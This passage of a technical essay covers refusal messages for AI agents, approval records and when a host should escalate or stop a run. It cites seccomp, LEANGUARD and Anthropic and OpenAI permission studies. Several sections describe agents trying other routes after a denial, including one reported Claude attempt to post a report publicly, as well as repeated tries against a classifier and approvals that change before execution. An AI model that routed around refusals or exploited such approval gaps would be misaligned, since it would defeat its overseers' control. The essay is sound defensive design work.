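reason: rule EXT-2 allows reports to go only to internal addresses;
  share.example.com is external
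retry: the host will refuse the same call again
what would change this: an internal address, or the manager's
  recorded approval of this file for this address
whom to ask: the manager, with the ask_manager tool
```

None of the studies tested this complete message, and the evidence for its fields is uneven.

| Field | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Status | Indirect: agents react differently to refusals and faults |
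| Forbidden | None |
| Reason | Direct, but only in combination with a hint |
| Retry | Indirect, from repeated calls and rate limits |
| What would change this | Direct, but in combination with the reason; also from tests of tool errors |
| Whom to ask | None |

**Status.** The host can fill in this field reliably for calls it refused itself. It has less information when a command fails inside the sandbox. If the company's publishing script can't resolve an outside address, for example, the host should report that the sandbox has no network access and that this may be the cause. Cloudflare (2026), which protects and delivers websites, already uses a similar field in its structured error messages for agents, which it extended to server faults in April. According to Cloudflare, agents can use the category in each message to classify the failure, and other fields indicate whether to retry and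 whether the site's owner has to act. This shows that the format is practical, but not that agents do better with it.

A refusal should make clear whether the policy forbids one method or the result. If an agent is blocked from uploading the monthly report to an outside server and the message mentions only the upload call, the agent could reasonably try emailing the file to an outside address instead. In Boundary-Bench, agents looked for other routes after a bare error, and the policy often allowed those routes. OpenAI's instruction to Codex after a reviewer's denial already covers the outcome as well as the command, but neither LEANGUARD's experiment nor Xu and Wu's isolated the effect of such wording. The description of what is forbidden must also be narrow enough to leave the agent a way to finish its task. Forbidding "sending the monthly report", for example, would rule out sending it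 to the internal server too. The host still has to check every later call, because the agent may ignore the message.

**Reason and what would change the answer.** These two fields have the best support, and LEANGUARD's explained denials combined them. The agent must be able to meet the condition for changing the answer. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. One draft rule would have blocked every action until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups needed for authentication. The system exempted those lookups before using the rule. Otherwise, a message asking the agent to authenticate the customer first would have been accurate, but the agent couldn't have followed it.

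*EXTree* (2026) mentions two early access control systems that explained denials to people. KNOW worked out the smallest changes that would allow access and had separate policies on how much of this to disclose. CUE distinguished attributes that a user can change from fixed ones. An agent host could do the same, for example by leaving out a condition that depends on the manager's rank or by withholding a reason that would reveal a confidential project.

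Stating the condition in a refusal is risky if the agent can meet it just by claiming to have done so. A web page could contain "the manager has approved this upload", and the agent might repeat it to the host. LEANGUARD ignores such text and accepts only a recorded confirmation for the exact action and arguments, which works once. This is why the sample message specifies the manager's *recorded* approval of this file for this address.

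The **retry** field would indicate whether an agent should repeat a call, much as a database's error code can indicate whether a program should rerun a transaction. LEANGUARD's agents often repeated the same call after a bare denial, and the explanation reduced this even though it didn't explicitly mention retries. In Gumaan's small models, an instruction not to repeat calls didn't reduce repetition, so the host shouldn't rely on this field to prevent loops.

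A retry can also need new permission even if the first attempt failed for technical reasons. In another case from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the call failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without asking, and the enforcement point blocked the second call because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a person, with a summary that included the rule's identifier. This is only one case, but it is a good argument for including an identifier such as EXT-2 in the reason, so the agent can pass it to someone who can look it up.

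**Whom to ask.** No experiment here compared refusals with and without this field. Xu and Wu's results suggest naming a tool the agent has, such as `ask_manager`, because "contact your administrator" may be another step it can't carry out. If nobody is available during the run, the field could instead contain an instruction to mention the refusal in the agent's final report.

The message uses few tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) describes another enforcement point whose explanations averaged about 250 to 310 tokens in tests. The sample message is shorter than that. Because it stays in the prompt, the host can answer a repeated call with just the status and the rule's identifier.

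## When should a refusal go to a person or end the run?

With the sample refusal for the monthly report, the agent is responsible for asking the manager. The host could instead hold the upload and ask the manager itself, or end the agent's run. Linux can hold a system call in much the same way, and the limits of its mechanism also apply to approvals for agents.

### How a supervisor answers a system call

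The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes user notification in detail. A process that installs a filter can request a special handle and pass it to a supervisor, such as a container manager with more privileges. When the process later makes a call that the filter leaves to the supervisor, the following happens:

1. The kernel pauses the thread before the call runs.
2. The supervisor reads the request from the handle. It contains the call's number and arguments, the thread's ID and a *cookie*, a number that identifies this notification.
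3. If an argument is a pointer, the supervisor can look up the value in the program's memory, which a filter can't do.
4. The supervisor checks with the kernel that the cookie is still valid, meaning that the program still exists and is still waiting on this call.
5. The supervisor sends its answer with the cookie, and the kernel resumes the thread.

The check in step 4 matters because the program may have ended and Linux may have given its ID to another program, in which case the supervisor would be reading the wrong program's memory. Even if the program is still running, a signal can interrupt the call, and the program may then reuse that memory for something else. The supervisor therefore has to repeat the check after every read, before it acts on what it found.

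The answer can be an error number, a substitute result or "continue", which makes the kernel run the original call. The manual's example program supervises `mkdir`, the call that creates a directory, and uses all three:

- If the path starts with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory itself and returns a substitute result.
- If the path starts with `./`, it answers "continue".
- For any other path, it returns the error "Operation not supported".

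In the same example, the supervisor returns the error and exits if the path is `/bye`. The program's next `mkdir` call then fails with ENOSYS, so the program may try an older call instead of waiting for a decision. If the supervisor keeps running but never responds, the program stays paused until a signal interrupts it.

### Approving one call and running another

When a supervisor reads a file name from the program's memory and answers "continue", the kernel reads the name again as it runs the call. An attacker who controls another thread can change the name in between. The same problem keeps seccomp filters from following pointers, and the Linux manual warns that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should answer "continue" only if the kernel or some other mechanism would block an unsafe version of the call anyway.

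A supervisor that performs the operation itself can use its own copy of the arguments. Since Linux 5.9, it can open a file and pass the resulting descriptor to the program, so changing the file name later doesn't affect which file the program gets.

Approvals for agents can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the manager approves sending the monthly report to the auditors' file-sharing site, and the agent then adds a sheet of salaries to the file before uploading it. The tool, file name and address still match what the manager approved, but the contents have changed. An approval therefore has to cover one exact call, including the state of whatever the call acts on.

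LEANGUARD's single-use confirmations come close to this. Sankar and colleagues tie each one to the exact action and arguments, the resource affected, the details the user saw and a digest of the relevant data. If any of these changes, the confirmation becomes invalid. In one of their two test environments, it also expires after ten minutes. Many hosts are less strict. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that in four of the eight agent runtimes they could measure, the operation could change between approval and execution. European payment rules, by contrast, tie an approval to the exact amount and payee.

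Even a strict record is reliable only if the person's answer is recorded correctly. LEANGUARD's proofs don't cover the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation. In the experiments, the model that simulated the confirmation screen sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

Standing permissions give up this precision for convenience. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI.

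### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more carefully, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

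Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

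| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The published totals and the two counts of disagreements imply that the tester and the classifier would together have stopped 943 commands if both had reviewed every one, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

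Anthropic sells the product and published the study alongside its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this experiment. A reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, so the catch rates alone don't show which reviewer is better.

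Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the classifier missed 17%.

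### What others have found

The largest independent data set comes from a browser game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, in more than 40,000 runs. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the commands differed and the players knew they were looking for threats. About a third of the game's commands were threats, whereas a developer may go for weeks without seeing one. The game does suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they expect one.

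Players' accuracy depended heavily on what the command looked like. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% of players approved `npm run analyze`. That command runs whatever script a project file defines, and in the game the script sent data to an outside address. The log above the prompt displayed the script, so most players had probably not read it. Players were also sometimes too cautious, and 45% blocked a command that only cleared old build output.

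Bug reports suggest that uninformative prompts are a problem outside games too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for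 how much each person used agents. These figures are developers' own estimates, and the sample wasn't representative.

Some evidence also suggests that people review less carefully with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell. The agents' code may have improved, though, and reviewing code is slower than answering a permission prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, users could describe lapses in their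 oversight but might not recognise one as it occurred.

None of these studies repeats Anthropic's experiment, so they don't confirm that people in general catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. But there is good independent evidence that people approve many requests without examining them.

A host should therefore ask a person rarely, and about things the person can judge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. The question should also describe the action's effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts indicate whether an action can be undone. For the monthly report, the host might ask "Send the June report to share.example.com, outside the company? Nobody can recall it afterwards" instead of showing a line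 of `curl` options. This seems sensible, but the studies here didn't test whether such prompts improve decisions.

### Refuse first, ask later

Claude Code's auto mode handles most refusals without involving the user. The agent continues after each one until it has been refused three times in a row or 20 times in total. The host then asks a person or, in the March 2026 version, ends an unattended run.

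Codex works similarly. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. Codex also stops a run after repeated denials.

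The case for limiting repeated refusals is that no classifier catches everything. Suppose that each dangerous attempt has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, as in Anthropic's March test, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

- 17% if the agent makes one attempt
- 43% if it makes three (1 − 0.83³)
- 98% if it makes 20 (1 − 0.83²⁰)

Real attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so a classifier that blocks one will probably block the next. The last two figures are therefore too high, but every further attempt still adds some risk. The limit on total refusals matters because an agent that makes permitted calls between its attempts may never be refused three times in a row.

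The same limits rarely interrupt harmless work. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees. If these mistakes were independent, a run of 200 harmless calls would have about a one in 80,000 chance of three refusals in a row, and reaching 20 refusals in total would take 5,000 harmless calls on average. An agent doing harmless work is most likely to reach a limit by repeatedly retrying a call that the classifier wrongly refuses.

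Some requests should bypass the counting. Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff that closely resembles the reporting example. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused, and the user got a prompt asking what to do next.

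According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no Claude Code mode automatically approves commands that delete certain critical directories, or calls to tools for which the user has demanded a prompt. These requests go to a person, except in an unattended run with permission checks otherwise switched off, where Claude Code denies them.

The person who should answer may also be asleep or in a meeting. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a host that pauses the agent until the user answers or a time limit passes. If time runs out, the host blocks the call and records the event. This is better than the ENOSYS error a program gets when its supervisor has exited, as long as the agent learns that nobody answered and doesn't mistake the timeout for a "no".

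### What it costs to kill at the first refusal

Seccomp can kill a program at its first forbidden call, and an agent host could do the same. The cost depends on how often the enforcement point refuses harmless calls. If it wrongly refuses a share *f* of them, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a run of *n* harmless calls ends early is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At Anthropic's 0.4%, a run of 200 calls gives:

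1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So about 55% of entirely harmless runs would end before they finished. The table varies the rate and the length.

| Share of harmless calls refused | 50 calls | 200 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The lowest rate is the share of all actions that Codex's reviewer denied in OpenAI's illustration. Some of those denials were probably right, so the true false-positive rate would be lower. The highest is the false-positive rate of the fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier, before a slower second stage corrects most of its mistakes. If each run makes 200 calls, an enforcement point could wrongly refuse at most about one call in 3,900 without losing more than 5% of harmless runs. With 1,000 calls per run, the limit would be about one in 19,500.

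Real mistakes aren't independent, because a classifier that misjudges a harmless command will often misjudge it again. False positives therefore cluster in fewer runs than the formula predicts. Many calls, such as reading a file, also never reach the classifier. As a rough check, Anthropic reports that about 10% of the software company Gusto's sessions in auto mode included a denial. At a rate of 0.4%, the formula reaches 10% after only 26 calls. Ending every run at its first refusal would still have stopped about one in ten of Gusto's sessions, including those in which the agent could have continued safely.

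With "refuse and continue", a false positive usually means the agent has to make one extra attempt, which Anthropic gives as a reason for its design. A missing rule in a seccomp filter tends to kill the program at the same point every time, so a developer can find the problem and add the rule. A classifier's mistakes are harder to fix because they are scattered over many different commands.

### Violations that could justify an immediate stop

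Refusing a call prevents the harm it would have done. Ending the run as well makes sense only if the attempt is a sign that later calls will be dangerous, and if honest agents almost never attempt such a call.

The severity of an action alone doesn't justify ending the run or sending the refusal to a person. In another incident that Anthropic reports, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Claude then either found a safer way or asked the user, so a refusal was enough even for a very destructive mistake.

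Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: an agent may be overeager, misunderstand what it is affecting, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue a goal of its own. A clear refusal may be enough for an overeager or mistaken agent. An agent following an attacker's instructions is more likely to try again. The host can observe the call but not its cause, so it has to choose its response by the type of action.

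LEANGUARD has a list that could serve as a starting point. In one of its test environments, Sankar and colleagues define eight operations that no approval can permit. They include:

- disabling security controls
- erasing audit logs
- exporting credentials
- escalating privileges
- installing software that persists after the run

LEANGUARD only refuses these operations and lets the agent continue. But the first two would remove the means of catching the next attempt, and an agent preparing a monthly report has no legitimate use for any of the five. The case for stopping the agent is even stronger if the host has just detected planted instructions in something the agent read.

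An immediate stop should depend on exact rules, not on a classifier's general estimate of danger. If a rule wrongly matched one harmless call in 100,000, it would end only about 0.2% of runs with 200 calls. Even exact rules need testing against the agent's real work. An agent that maintains servers may have good reasons to change security settings, and a rule that suits the reporting agent would keep ending the server agent's runs.

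The host can suspend an agent without ending the run by not sending the next request, since a model does nothing between requests. The conversation and files stay as they were, so a person can examine them. If the alarm was false, that person can resume the run, which isn't possible with a killed process. The host needs to end the run only if nobody will review it, or if the agent's environment may be compromised.

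### What a sudden stop leaves half done

Suspending the model doesn't suspend everything it has started. A command may still be running in the background, a second agent may be working on part of the task, and an outside service may be processing a request. Stopping only one of several agents can leave the others waiting for a result that never comes or working with half-changed files, much like the trouble the Linux manual describes for killing a single thread.

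The host can avoid some of this by stopping between calls. It checks each call before the call runs, so the refused one has changed nothing. For the rest, an orderly stop might go as follows:

1. The host refuses all new calls from the agent and from any agents it started.
2. It lets harmless calls that are already running finish, because interrupting a file copy or a database import can leave a worse mess. It cancels calls that could continue the violation.
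3. It records each call as successful, failed or unknown, as LEANGUARD does, and doesn't repeat the unknown ones.
4. It saves the conversation and the files.
5. It notifies a person of the refused call, the finished work and the calls with unknown outcomes.

Suppose the host stops the reporting agent when it tries to send the report outside. The finished report is still in the workspace, and a copy may have reached the internal server. The manager is still waiting for the report and, unless the host sends a notice, will know only that it hasn't arrived.
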